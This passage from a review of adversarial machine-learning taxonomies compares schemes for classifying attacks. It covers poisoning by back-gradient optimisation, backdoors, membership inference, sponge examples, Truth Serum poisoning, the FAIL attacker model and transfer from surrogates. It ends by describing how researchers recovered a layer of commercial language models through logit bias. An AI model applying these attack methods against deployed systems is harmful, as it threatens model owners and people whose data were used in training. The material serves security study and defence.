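The inner problem (5) is ordinary training on the clean data *D_tr* and the poison *D_c′*. In the outer problem (4), the attacker chooses the poison to maximise the trained model's loss on a separate set of clean data, *D_val*. The poison affects this loss only through the learned parameters *w*⋆.

This is the error-generic version. An error-specific attacker relabels the clean data with the answers they want the model to give, and minimises the loss on these labels. They can keep the true labels for samples that they want the model to classify correctly. An attacker with limited knowledge solves the same problem using substitute data or a surrogate learner.

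A one-parameter learner shows how the levels fit together. Suppose training sets *w* to the average of the training points, and nine clean points average 0. The attacker adds a tenth point with value *c*, so *w* becomes *c*/10. If the loss on clean data is the squared distance of *w* from 0, it equals *c*²/100, so the attacker makes *c* as large as Φ allows. If Φ limits *c* to 10, the added point moves the average from 0 to 1.

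With a real learner, nobody can write the parameters as a formula in *c*. The older method uses the fact that training ends where the gradient of the objective is zero. If this is still true after the poison moves slightly, one can work out how the parameters must have shifted. But the computation involves a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix has 10^12 entries, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The method also assumes that training has reached its minimum quite precisely, which is hard to achieve with a deep network.

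Muñoz-González and colleagues got round this with back-gradient optimisation. They trained the model for a limited number of steps, 60 in their digit experiments, then ran the steps backwards to work out how each one depended on the poisoned point. They could recompute the earlier parameters in reverse, so they didn't have to store them. They used the result to move the poisoned point in the most harmful direction, then repeated the process. With this method, attackers could poison neural networks directly, whereas earlier attackers had needed a surrogate.

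The review's example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It tests an error-generic attack on a simple linear classifier that learns from 200 clean images of the digits 0, 4 and 9, and compares the attack with random mislabelling. Muñoz-González and colleagues had reported larger tests on all ten digits, with 1,000 clean training images. Poisoning less than 6% of the data almost doubled the classifier's error rate and did much more harm than random mislabelling. In an error-specific test, the attacker wanted the classifier to read 8s as 3s. With less than 4% of the data poisoned, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, and most of the misread 8s were classified as 3s.

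They describe the attack on the 8s as a targeted availability attack. By the review's definitions, it could equally be called an integrity attack, since the attacker gets a chosen wrong answer and classification of the other digits is hardly affected. Their reasoning seems to be that someone who relies on the classifier to read 8s has lost a normal function of the system. Whether an attack "compromises normal system operation" evidently depends on how much of the operation has to fail, and the scheme sets no threshold.

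The same group tested poisoning on spam and malware detectors trained on only 100 examples. When the attacker knew everything about a spam filter and controlled 15% of its training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. Points prepared against one linear classifier transferred to the other with about the same effect, and to the neural network with a smaller but still noticeable effect. Points prepared against the network did little harm to the linear classifiers. In these tests, an attacker who didn't know the target model would have done better with a simple surrogate than with a complicated one, but the training sets were tiny and the models were small even for 2017.

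Some services give attackers a way to influence the training data. PDFRate, an online malware detector, let users say whether its verdict on a file was right, and a malicious user could have lied. Biggio and Roli cite Tay as evidence that poisoning occurs outside the laboratory. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and began posting racist comments, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. They also mention an accusation, which the company denied, that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had fed false samples to a shared malware database to mislead its competitors. Neither case comes with measurements like those from the laboratory, and it isn't clear that the alleged Kaspersky attack happened.

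### The summary grid and its blanks

The review classifies the main attacks in a grid by only two of the many properties it describes: the security violation and whether the attacker manipulates test data or training data.

| | **Integrity**: errors that leave normal operation intact | **Availability**: errors that disrupt normal operation | **Privacy**: queries that reveal confidential information about the model or its users |
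|---|---|---|---|
| **Test data** | Evasion (adversarial examples) | *Empty* | Model extraction (stealing) and model inversion (hill-climbing attacks) |
| **Training data** | Poisoning to allow later intrusions, such as backdoors and neural-network trojans | Poisoning to maximise classification error | *Empty* |

Model extraction is copying a model by querying it. Model inversion is reconstructing private data from a model's outputs, such as the stored face or fingerprint that a security system checks users against. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the review's example, a network classifies traffic signs correctly, except that it labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign has a particular mark on it. The attacker can publish the corrupted network and wait for companies to build it into their products.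 Biggio and Roli count the attack as poisoning even if the attacker edits a finished model, although the "training data" row doesn't fit that case.

The blanks reflect what researchers were studying in 2018, and later work has filled them. One blank, privacy attacks through the training data, was questionable even then, because Biggio, Roli and others had described such an attack four years earlier in the example of the planted PDF files. The other blank is availability attacks on test data. Barreno and colleagues had filled that cell with floods of bounce messages, which had little to do with learning. Leaving it empty is arguably more honest, but a designer who uses the grid as a checklist will find no attack there to consider.

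Biggio and Roli leave the attacker's knowledge out of the grid, explaining that attackers can stage all these attacks at different levels of knowledge, and that someone who knows too little can begin with a privacy attack to learn more. The columns are therefore less separate than they look, because an attacker may extract a copy of a model either as an end in itself or to prepare another attack.

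Biggio and Roli say that their scheme covers only supervised learning, in which the training data come with the right answers. For other tasks they refer to similar threat models, such as those for clustering, where an algorithm groups data without labels. They also say that they don't treat privacy attacks thoroughly. Those attacks have a column in the grid but no counterpart to equations (2) to (5), so in practice Biggio and Roli formulate only evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems.

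Biggio and Roli's most serious reservation is about attacks nobody has imagined. A designer can model what they call "known unknowns" but not "unknown unknowns", terms they borrow from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. The designer must specify *A*, θ and Φ before using equation (1), which finds the best attack within them. The equation does not cover an attacker whose aims differ from *A*, and in discussing defences based on game theory, Biggio and Roli concede that real attackers' aims may not match those researchers have assumed.

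Around 2005, for example, spammers began to put their message in an attached picture, where a filter that reads words could not find it. A designer who had defined Φ as adding, dropping and misspelling words could have drawn a careful security evaluation curve and learned nothing about this attack, because it lay outside Φ. When filters began to extract text from pictures, spammers changed the set of possible moves again by covering the pictures with random noise to defeat the filters.

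To handle such surprises, Biggio and Roli recommend systems that detect inputs unlike their training data and ask a person for help if necessary. The iCub robot's rejection rule was a small example. It worked as long as the deep features of the altered pictures differed from those of the training data. When the attacker could alter the picture more, the detergent bottle's features matched those of an ordinary cup, and the rule failed.

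## What the attacker wants

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's goal by the security violation, the samples under attack and the kind of error. Other researchers divide goals differently, and some use the same terms to mean different things. "Targeted" has at least three senses, and "availability" has about as many.

### Four goals for misleading a classifier

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015, though most later work dates it to 2016, when it appeared at a conference) listed four goals for someone who attacks a trained neural network. To see how the goals differ, suppose a network gives a photograph of a stop sign a score of 0.95 for "stop", 0.03 for "speed limit" and 0.02 for "give way".

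| Goal | What the attacker achieves | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The right answer gets a lower score | "Stop" falls to 0.55 |
| Misclassification | Any wrong answer wins | "Speed limit" or "give way" scores highest |
| Targeted misclassification | Some input ends up in a chosen class | The network labels a pattern of speckles "speed limit" |
| Source/target misclassification | A given input ends up in a chosen class | The network labels the stop-sign photograph "speed limit" |

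The last two goals, targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification, differ in what the attacker starts from. Anh Nguyen and colleagues had made "fooling images", which look like noise to a person but which a network confidently labels as, say, a television. These have no true class, so Papernot and colleagues count them as targeted misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a vehicle until a network labelled it an ostrich, which was a source/target attack because it started from a real picture. Papernot and colleagues' own source/target attack made a network read handwritten digits as any other digit the attacker chose, with 97% success, by changing about 4% of the pixels.

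*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) reproduced the list in a chart of attack difficulty, but the goals are only partly in order. The top goal includes the two below it, because a stop sign that the network reads as "speed limit" is both misclassified and in the chosen class. Neither of the two middle goals includes the other, though. Someone who makes a fooling image has no original to get wrong, and someone who accepts any wrong answer has no control over the class. A fooling image may even be the easier of the two to make, since the attacker can start from any image.

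Later papers also define targeted and source/target attacks differently. In *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a targeted attack makes the network classify every adversarial input as, for example, "cat", while a source/target attack does this only to images of dogs. The two attacks then differ in how many classes they work on, and the distinction no longer involves fooling images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that Carlini and Wagner use "targeted" for what Papernot and colleagues call source/target.

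Researchers have largely ignored confidence reduction, the least ambitious of the attacker's goals. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) remarks that the literature on adversarial examples had not explored it at all. It can still do harm. If an intrusion detector raises an alarm only when its score for "attack" is above 0.9, an attacker who lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55 avoids the alarm, even though "attack" is still the highest-scoring label. Biggio and Roli's error specificity doesn't cover this goal, because it applies only to attackers who want a wrong label.

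### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy

All four of these goals concern the integrity of the model's answers. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security, uses a wider scheme based on the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or its data. An attack on integrity induces "particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's choosing". An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or using the system. *SoK* adds privacy as a fourth property, for the people whose data the model learned from.

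They then note that integrity and availability are "closely related in goal and method, as are confidentiality and privacy". Attacks on integrity and availability both interfere with the model's output, often by the same means, such as altered inputs or poisoned training data. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy both extract information.

The 2018 version of *SoK*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, distinguishes confidentiality from privacy by who distrusts whom. A financial firm that doesn't trust its model's users wants to keep the model confidential. Patients who don't trust the owner of a medical model may want their records kept confidential from the owner, or protected from other users who try to recover them through the model. The attacker could use the same technique in each case.

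Integrity and availability are harder to separate. Papernot and colleagues call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation", because whether wrong answers make a system unusable depends on what the system does with them. They discuss attacks on a model's confidence under integrity, with the alarm threshold as their example, but a paragraph earlier they list confidence among the things an availability attack reduces. Confidence reduction, the lowest goal in the 2015 ranking, therefore belongs in two of the 2016 classes.

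### One sticker, several labels

In Biggio and Roli's review, "targeted" refers to "a specific set of samples", and in the 2015 ladder it refers to "a specific target class". *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) follows Biggio and Roli's headings closely but defines targeted attacks as those "against a specific ML algorithm or architecture". Earlier, when summarising Barreno and colleagues, it calls an attack targeted if "a particular instance is the focus".

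Suppose an attacker puts a patterned sticker on the stop sign at one crossing so that passing cars won't recognise the sign. The attacker doesn't care what the cars mistake it for, and has designed the pattern to fool many different networks. Call this the crossing sticker. Now suppose another attacker designs a sticker that makes one manufacturer's network misread any stop sign as a speed limit sign. Call this the fleet sticker.

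| Definition of "targeted" | Crossing sticker | Fleet sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen samples (Biggio and Roli) | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
| Chosen wrong class (Papernot and colleagues) | Not targeted | Targeted |
| Chosen algorithm or architecture (Xiong and colleagues, on threat modelling) | Indiscriminate | Targeted |
| Chosen instance (Xiong and colleagues, summarising the 2006 scheme) | Targeted | Indiscriminate |

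The two stickers get different labels under every definition, and neither keeps the same label under all three. Each definition captures something a defender would want to know. Whoever maintains the crossing needs to know that someone has singled it out, a car maker needs to know which wrong answers an attacker can force, and a city buying cars needs to know whether a mix of makes would limit the damage. But because "targeted" can refer to any of the three, a success rate for "targeted attacks" means little until the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

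The taxonomies define "availability" differently. Biggio and Roli's definition covers any attack that compromises "the normal system functionalities available to legitimate users", but the heading in their grid mentions only misclassifications. Papernot and colleagues include attacks on speed and access, while Xiong and colleagues define an availability violation as an "overload of false positives".

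The crossing sticker is an integrity attack in Biggio and Roli's taxonomy, since the cars otherwise work normally. Xiong and colleagues would presumably agree, counting the missed sign as a false negative. In Papernot and colleagues' 2016 scheme, it could be an attack on integrity or availability. The attacker has caused wrong outputs, which they list under integrity, but hasn't chosen any particular output, and their example of an availability attack makes a car behave erratically.

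The taxonomies disagree more plainly if the attacker instead puts a sticker on a speed-limit sign so that cars see a stop sign and halt. Papernot and colleagues call a nearly identical case denial of service. For Biggio and Roli it is still an integrity attack, because the network reads every other sign correctly. By Xiong and colleagues' definitions it is neither, because it causes a single false positive, not a false negative or an overload. Papernot and colleagues also changed their minds about who loses the service. In 2016 they described the halted car as blocking the motorway for everyone, but in 2018 they said the owner loses the use of the car, and they put the availability of the road to other vehicles outside their scope.

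### What a model can give away

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in another *SoK*, sorted the attacks that reveal something about training data. Three goals are the most common among these attacks. In *membership inference*, the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of patients with an infection, finding that a person's record was included reveals that they had it. In *reconstruction*, the attacker recovers training examples, such as a number that a language model has memorised. In *property inference*, the attacker learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women in it, or the test environment in which a company collected its malware samples.

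The attacker's goals also include attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a record and works out the rest. Another goal is to tell apart two training sets that differ in one record, the test behind differential privacy.

Salem and colleagues found that researchers had defined even membership inference in ways that differ in small but important details. They wanted definitions exact enough to compare, so they wrote each one as a game between an attacker and a challenger who plays the part of the system. The basic membership game, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues had introduced, goes like this:

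1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population and flips a fair coin.
2. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new record from the population.
3. The challenger trains a model on the training set and gives the attacker both the model and the record.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

The score is the attacker's *advantage*:

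advantage = 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1

Pure guessing gives an advantage of 0, being right 75% of the time gives 0.5, and always being right gives 1. For other games, the advantage is (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is how well the attacker would do without the model. The baseline matters when the answer is easy to guess. If 95% of patients share a diagnosis, an attacker who names a patient's diagnosis correctly 96% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2.

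One published variant of the game requires that the new record in step 2 not already be in the training set, which can give an attacker an advantage without looking at the model. Suppose one record makes up half the population and the training set has ten records. The training set almost certainly contains this common record, so the new record will almost never be a copy of it. An attacker who guesses "heads" whenever the common record turns up, and "tails" otherwise, is right about 75% of the time, which is an advantage of about 0.5. Under the original rules, the same strategy gives an advantage of 0.

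What the game measures also depends on who chooses the record. It measures the risk to an average person if the challenger picks the record at random, but the worst case, usually someone whose data are unusual, if the attacker picks it. Two teams could both test the same model for "membership inference" and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe.

Defining the attacks as games also exposed questions that their names had obscured. Attribute inference and one version of model inversion have the same rules, except that the record comes from the training set in attribute inference and from the whole population in model inversion. A model that has learned a link between smoking and lung disease helps anyone guess a smoker's risk of the disease, even if that smoker's data was never used. Salem and colleagues leave open whether that is a breach of privacy. They also describe an attack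 that has the form of property inference, since the attacker decides which of two distributions the data came from. The distributions differ only in whether one person took part, so the attacker's aim is membership inference.

For every ordered pair of their five goals, they either prove that protection against one implies protection against the other or construct a case in which it doesn't. No verbal taxonomy of attacks includes a comparable analysis. They used the same method to show that a scenario earlier researchers had called membership inference is a combination of membership and property inference. The games make agreement much easier to reach than prose definitions do, because two people who disagree can compare them line by line. However, each game covers one narrow situation, and winning it doesn't show how much harm follows, which depends on how sensitive the data are.

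Salem and colleagues leave out model theft because copying a model doesn't directly reveal anything about its training data. Biggio and Roli put it in the same column, "Privacy / Confidentiality", as attacks on people's data. Papernot and colleagues distinguish privacy from confidentiality, which suits model theft better. The victim is the model's owner, who loses something valuable even if the training data were public and weren't about anyone. Differential privacy would not help the owner, since it doesn't hide the model's general behaviour. Model theft therefore violates confidentiality, and becomes a matter of privacy only if the thief then uses the copy to find out about the training data.

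### Filling the blanks in the 2018 grid

The two empty cells in Biggio and Roli's grid are for availability attacks on test data and privacy attacks through training data. Researchers have since published attacks of both kinds.

In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described *sponge examples*, inputs that make a network use far more energy and time than usual. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* quotes their premise that inputs of the same size can need "very different amounts of time and energy". In image recognition, the attack works against chips that save computation by skipping zeros. Many of a network's internal values are normally zero, and a sponge example makes more of them non-zero. If an ordinary picture produces 400 non-zero values in a layer of 1,000 and a sponge example produces 700, the chip has 75% more values to process. At most, the attacker can cancel the savings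 from skipping.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes the two original ways of making sponge examples for image networks. One evolves random images over many generations, which an attacker can do without access to the model's internals. The other uses gradients and requires full access to the model.

The effects on language systems were much larger. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold on language models they had full access to. On a commercial translation service that they could only query, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. These figures are for particular systems in 2020, and the translation result comes from one case study, but a delay that long would matter to any service with many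 users.

A sponge example is an availability attack on test data, so it belongs in the cell that Biggio and Roli's table leaves empty. It doesn't match their availability heading, though, because the heading refers to misclassifications and a sponge example leaves the predicted class unchanged. Their written definition is broad enough to include it, as is the 2016 scheme, which mentions speed. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described a similar attack that floods a slow image filter with attachments, but it relies on the number of images, whereas a sponge example relies on the content of the input.

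*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis, Biggio, Roli and colleagues, 2022) then moved the attack to training time. An attacker who controls a few of the training updates, for instance because the victim has outsourced training, can produce a model that wastes energy on every input. In the paper's experiments, this almost completely cancelled the energy savings from specialised chips.

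The other blank was for privacy attacks through training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who adds examples to a training set once and can afterwards only query the finished model. The attacker wants to learn about other people's examples in the same set.

The attacker has to add data that makes the original example's presence have more effect on the model. Adding many copies of the target doesn't work, because the model then memorises it whether or not the original was there. Tramèr and colleagues show what does work with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the majority label of the most similar training examples. Suppose it consults three neighbours, and the target is a picture of a ship. The attacker adds two exact copies, labelled "ship" and "truck", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "truck". If the original is in the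 training set, the three nearest examples are the original and the two exact copies, and "ship" wins two to one. If it isn't, the nearest three are all the attacker's, and "truck" wins, so the attacker needs only one query to tell whether the original was there.

For neural networks, they added wrongly labelled copies of the target, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier with a large influence on the model. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 250 randomly chosen targets and between 1 and 16 copies of each. They trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the data, and treated each in turn as the victim, using the others to learn how scores differ between members and non-members.

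For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned network's score for the correct label was above 99.9% whether or not the picture was in the training set. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the set, the score was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture itself was in the set, and never above 2.4% if it wasn't. Any score above 2.4% therefore showed that the picture was in the set.

| Attack | Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
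|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, CIFAR-10, 8 copies | Members found when 0.1% of non-members are wrongly accused | 7% | 59% |
| Membership, CIFAR-10 | Non-members wrongly accused when half the members are found | 24% | 0.05% |
| Membership, the 5% of pictures hardest to infer, 4 copies | Members found when 0.1% of non-members are wrongly accused | 0.1% | 43% |
| Secret six-digit number in a language model's training text, 64 added sentences | Median number of guesses needed | 9,018 | 230 |

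Eight copies are about 0.03% of one network's training data. The result for the hardest pictures is perhaps the most worrying, because people with unremarkable data had seemed fairly safe from membership inference. However, the attacker needs to know the target picture or one very like it. Running all 250 attacks at once lowered the networks' accuracy from 92% to 88%, but an attacker with a single target would add far fewer wrong labels.

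Tramèr and colleagues also tried an attack on everyone's data at once. It could be used when two hospitals, for example, train a model together using cryptography that hides each one's records from the other. A dishonest partner who supplied half the data, all with the same label, could identify half of the other partner's training records while misidentifying 3% of records that weren't used in training. Without poisoning, identifying the same share meant misidentifying 24%. The cryptography doesn't prevent this attack, because the dishonest partner follows the protocol and manipulates only the data it supplies.

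Earlier work in this cell included the planted PDF files of 2014, attacks by someone who controls the training code, and poisoning to learn overall properties of the data. Truth Serum showed that a small amount of ordinary poisoning can expose individual records.

Crossing any two lists produces cells, so an attack that later fills one is weak evidence that the grid predicted it. The grid would deserve credit if it had helped somebody find the attack. There is no sign of this for Truth Serum. Tramèr and colleagues say their inspiration came from cryptography and web security, where attackers who can alter messages have often used that ability to read them. Sponge poisoning is a better candidate, because Cinà and colleagues took a known test-time attack and looked for its training-time counterpart, which is the sort of step that a grid with those two rows suggests.

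A later attack that fills a blank cell does not automatically count against a taxonomy. Biggio and Roli gave no reason for leaving their cells empty, so the later attacks contradict only the wording of the availability heading. Papernot and colleagues did give a reason for leaving out privacy attacks during training. They wrote that privacy at that stage depends entirely on the attacker's access to the computers holding the data, and that the use of machine learning makes no difference. The attacker in Truth Serum has no such access and still learns about other people's records by tampering with the training set. This tampering greatly increases the leak, although the leak itself happens later, when the attacker queries the model. A goal that fits none of the columns is a more serious problem than either blank, and NIST later had to add such a goal, misuse, for generative models.

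## What the attacker knows

Researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the target's internals. A white-box attacker knows everything, a grey-box attacker knows something in between, and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing. Taxonomies draw the boundaries between these categories in different places, and two attackers with the same label can know quite different things, even though people often use the labels as a scale from strong to weak.

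### What counts as black-box

NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 defines black-box attackers as having "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" of the system. They may be able to query the model, but they don't know how its owner trained it. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users.

Biggio and Roli call their lowest level of attacker knowledge "zero knowledge", but their attacker still knows the model's task and has a rough idea of its features and training data. In NIST's terms, this attacker has "minimal" knowledge, not "no knowledge at all".

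An attacker may need only a very rough idea of the target. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap* shows that attacks prepared on surrogates that share no classes with the target can still reliably push it towards a variety of its own classes. Biggio and Roli's point therefore makes little practical difference for images, because attackers already know that the features are pixels. It matters more for malware detectors, whose makers may keep the features secret.

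Biggio and Roli have labelled the same kind of attacker in two ways. Their review uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the features but has to find substitutes for the training data and the algorithm. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which Biggio and Roli co-wrote, calls this attacker black-box and uses the same formula, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). This attacker cannot query the target, whereas NIST's black-box attacker usually can. Neither is clearly weaker, because the first knows the features and has data similar to the training data, while the second gets answers from the target.

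NIST isn't consistent either. It treats knowledge of the features and access to data like the target's as grey-box assumptions, but it lists transfer from a surrogate model among the black-box methods.

### The FAIL model

Commercial systems fit poorly into the white-box, grey-box and black-box categories. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) give the example of a malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and a mixture of known and undisclosed features. They add that security companies tend to hide features, while studies of transfer attacks had mostly withheld the algorithm from the attacker. Their FAIL model has four separate dimensions for rating an attacker.

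| Dimension | What it records | A question to ask about a malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| **F**eatures | Which features the attacker can read | Does it use reputation scores that its maker keeps secret? |
| **A**lgorithm | Which learning algorithm the attacker has to work with | Is the type of classifier public, and are its parameters? |
| **I**nstances | Which labelled training examples the attacker has | Did its maker train it on a public collection or on customers' files? |
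| **L**everage | Which features the attacker can change | Can the attacker alter the program's code, or only the permissions it requests? |

Leverage, meaning which features the attacker can change, is not a kind of knowledge, and Biggio and Roli put it under capability, in the set of permitted changes Φ. Suciu and colleagues include it in their attacker model because the features that the attacker can't change may cancel out the effect of changes to the others.

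The four dimensions also make a good checklist for reading papers. For each one, Suciu and colleagues ask whether a paper states any limits on the attacker and whether its experiments test them. Carlini and Wagner do well on the algorithm dimension because they say the attacker needs the model's parameters for their evasion attack and then test what happens without them. But they don't discuss what the attacker knows about the features.

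Suciu and colleagues weakened two attacks one dimension at a time to find out how much each dimension matters. The first is Papernot and colleagues' evasion attack on handwritten digits. The second is StingRay, a poisoning attack that Suciu's team designed to get one particular input misclassified without controlling any labels. The attacker takes examples that already have the wanted label and makes them slightly more like the target. The researchers tried StingRay on a network that classifies small colour pictures and on Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware. In each test, they prepared the attack on a surrogate model built from the attacker's limited knowledge, then tried it on the real model.

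The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the real model. Where a cell has several figures, they come from different versions of the test. For poisoning, an attack counts only if it had also worked on the surrogate, because otherwise the attacker would not have launched it.

| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, pictures | Poisoning, malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
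| Some of the features | 3%, 7% | 63%, 71% | 3%, 12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10%, 20% | 65%, 67% | 33%, 35% |
| Some of the training examples | 18% | 68% | 27% |
| Some or all of the training examples, with similar ones instead | 18%, 19% | 69%, 62% | 21%, 29% |
| Control over some of the features | 4%, 34%, 80% | 70%, 71%, 78% | 32% |

The evasion attack rarely succeeded when the attacker lacked any one kind of knowledge, and the attacker would not have expected it to fail. When the surrogate had one layer too few, 99% of the attacks fooled the surrogate but only 10% fooled the target. Earlier work had reported success rates above 80% for attacks built on surrogates. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier researchers generated their surrogate's training data, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target. The choice of attack probably matters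 too, because this one stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, and Biggio and Roli had warned that such attacks transfer poorly.

Poisoning the picture classifier, by contrast, worked about as well with partial knowledge as with full knowledge. Missing features weakened the attack on the malware detector by far the most, and Suciu and colleagues suggest keeping features secret as a defence. Their attackers could not query the real detector, though, and an attacker who could might work out some of what was missing.

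They also conclude that an attack's success may not rise steadily with the attacker's knowledge. Some poisoners with less leverage did better than the unrestricted one, but the test used only 100 target pictures, so the gap between 70% and 78% could be chance.

### Why one scale cannot rank attackers

Biggio and Roli's θ covers four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the algorithm and the parameters. If each is either known or unknown, and we exclude the unlikely case of knowing the parameters without the algorithm, there are 12 possible attackers, who form 66 pairs. In 42 of these pairs, one attacker knows everything the other knows and more. In the other 24, each knows something the other doesn't, so ranking them on a single scale requires deciding which piece of knowledge is worth more.

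Whether an attacker is hurt more by missing features or missing training examples depends on the target. Against the malware detector, an attacker with all the training examples but only 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, while one with all the features but a tenth of the examples succeeded 27% of the time. Against the picture classifier, an attacker missing only the outer edge of each picture succeeded 71% of the time, and one missing 30% of the training examples succeeded 68% of the time. Biggio and Roli's four levels, which cover four of the 12 attackers, avoid this comparison only because each level down removes knowledge without adding any.

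### Knowledge and access

Knowledge is what the attacker has already learned about a system, while access is what the system lets the attacker do and see. In practice, the owner can take away access but not knowledge. A company can close an account, limit the number of queries or return less detail, but it can't make an attacker forget the model's architecture.

Taxonomies often mix what the attacker knows with what the attacker can do. NIST lists query access as one of six capabilities, then mentions it again when defining black-box attacks, a category meant to describe the attacker's knowledge. Biggio and Roli describe their black-box attacker as someone who queries the system, but θ, their notation for the attacker's knowledge, has no entry for queries. Suciu and colleagues treat the number of queries as a budget constraint, outside the four FAIL dimensions.

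NIST divides black-box evasion attacks by what the interface returns. In score-based attacks the attacker sees confidence scores, and in decision-based attacks only the final label. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the score changes. With labels alone, the output doesn't change until the input crosses the decision boundary, so the attacker has to search along it. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a limit of a few thousand a day would hardly slow down an attack on a single input.

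An attacker can also gain access outside the official interface. In 2020 Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker whose program runs on the same server as a language model can recover the sizes of all the model's hidden layers. A taxonomy that equates access with queries does not cover this attacker.

### What transfers, and why

Attackers with no access to the target depend on attacks transferring from surrogate models. Demontis and colleagues measured how well such attacks transfer, using handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images to train each target and another 5,900 for the surrogates. Twelve target models, from linear classifiers to neural networks, misclassified 1% to 3% of unaltered digits.

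The best surrogates were simple ones. The researchers trained one, a linear SVM with a heavy penalty on complexity, on only 1,180 images. At a medium attack strength, the digits they prepared against it made a neural network err 63% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who knew the network fully. Averaged over all twelve targets, the error rate was 64% with this surrogate and 41% with a more complex linear SVM. With all 5,900 images, the error rate rose to 69% with the simple surrogate but fell to 22% with the complex one. The extra data probably weakened the complexity penalty, which made the complex surrogate more erratic.

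A short calculation explains much of this. If the attacker makes a small change of size ε in the direction that looks best on the surrogate, the target's loss rises by about

increase = ε · ‖*g*‖ · cos α

Here *g* is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, so its length ‖*g*‖ measures how sensitive the target is, and α is the angle between this gradient and the surrogate's. An attacker who knows the target fully has α = 0 and gets the whole increase, while one whose surrogate gradient is 60 degrees off gets half. In the experiments, cos α correlated with the ratio of black-box to white-box success at 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for Android malware. An attacker can't calculate cos α without the target's gradient, so it is mainly useful to researchers and defenders. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies when the surrogate is trained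 on a different sample of data. If it varies a lot, the weak point the attacker finds may exist only in the surrogate.

In some of the poisoning tests, attacks prepared on a surrogate did more damage than attacks prepared on the target itself, probably because a smoother surrogate guides the gradient search past poor local optima. An attacker who knows the target fully can build that surrogate too, so knowing more doesn't make an attacker weaker. But white-box tests are usually meant to show the worst case, and a defender who tries only attacks prepared on the target may miss it.

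These were small models, and later work has not settled how well transfer works in general. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that evaluations of new methods were unsystematic and sometimes unfair, which made progress hard to judge. NIST still follows Demontis and colleagues in citing the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the main factors in transfer.

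### Stealing a layer of a language model

An attacker with enough access can learn what the owner meant to keep secret. In model extraction, some attackers only want a copy that does the task about as well as the original, while others want fidelity, a copy that gives the same answers on every input. High-fidelity extraction had worked only on small networks until Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of commercial OpenAI models.

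At each step, a language model computes a list of *h* numbers, and its last layer turns these into a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The model's width, *h*, is much smaller than its vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. As a result, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* basic lists. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, two lists are normally enough to build every other list the model can produce. An attacker who collects the scores for many prompts can therefore find the width by counting how many of the lists are independent. The attacker can also use these scores to recover the last layer itself, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

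Commercial interfaces don't return all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns, for the five most likely tokens. It also had a feature called logit bias, which let users raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this feature to reconstruct the remaining logits, and measured how many queries this took under several restrictions.

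| What the interface returns, with logit bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Log-probability of the top token, with only two bias values allowed | 1.0 | 6.1 |
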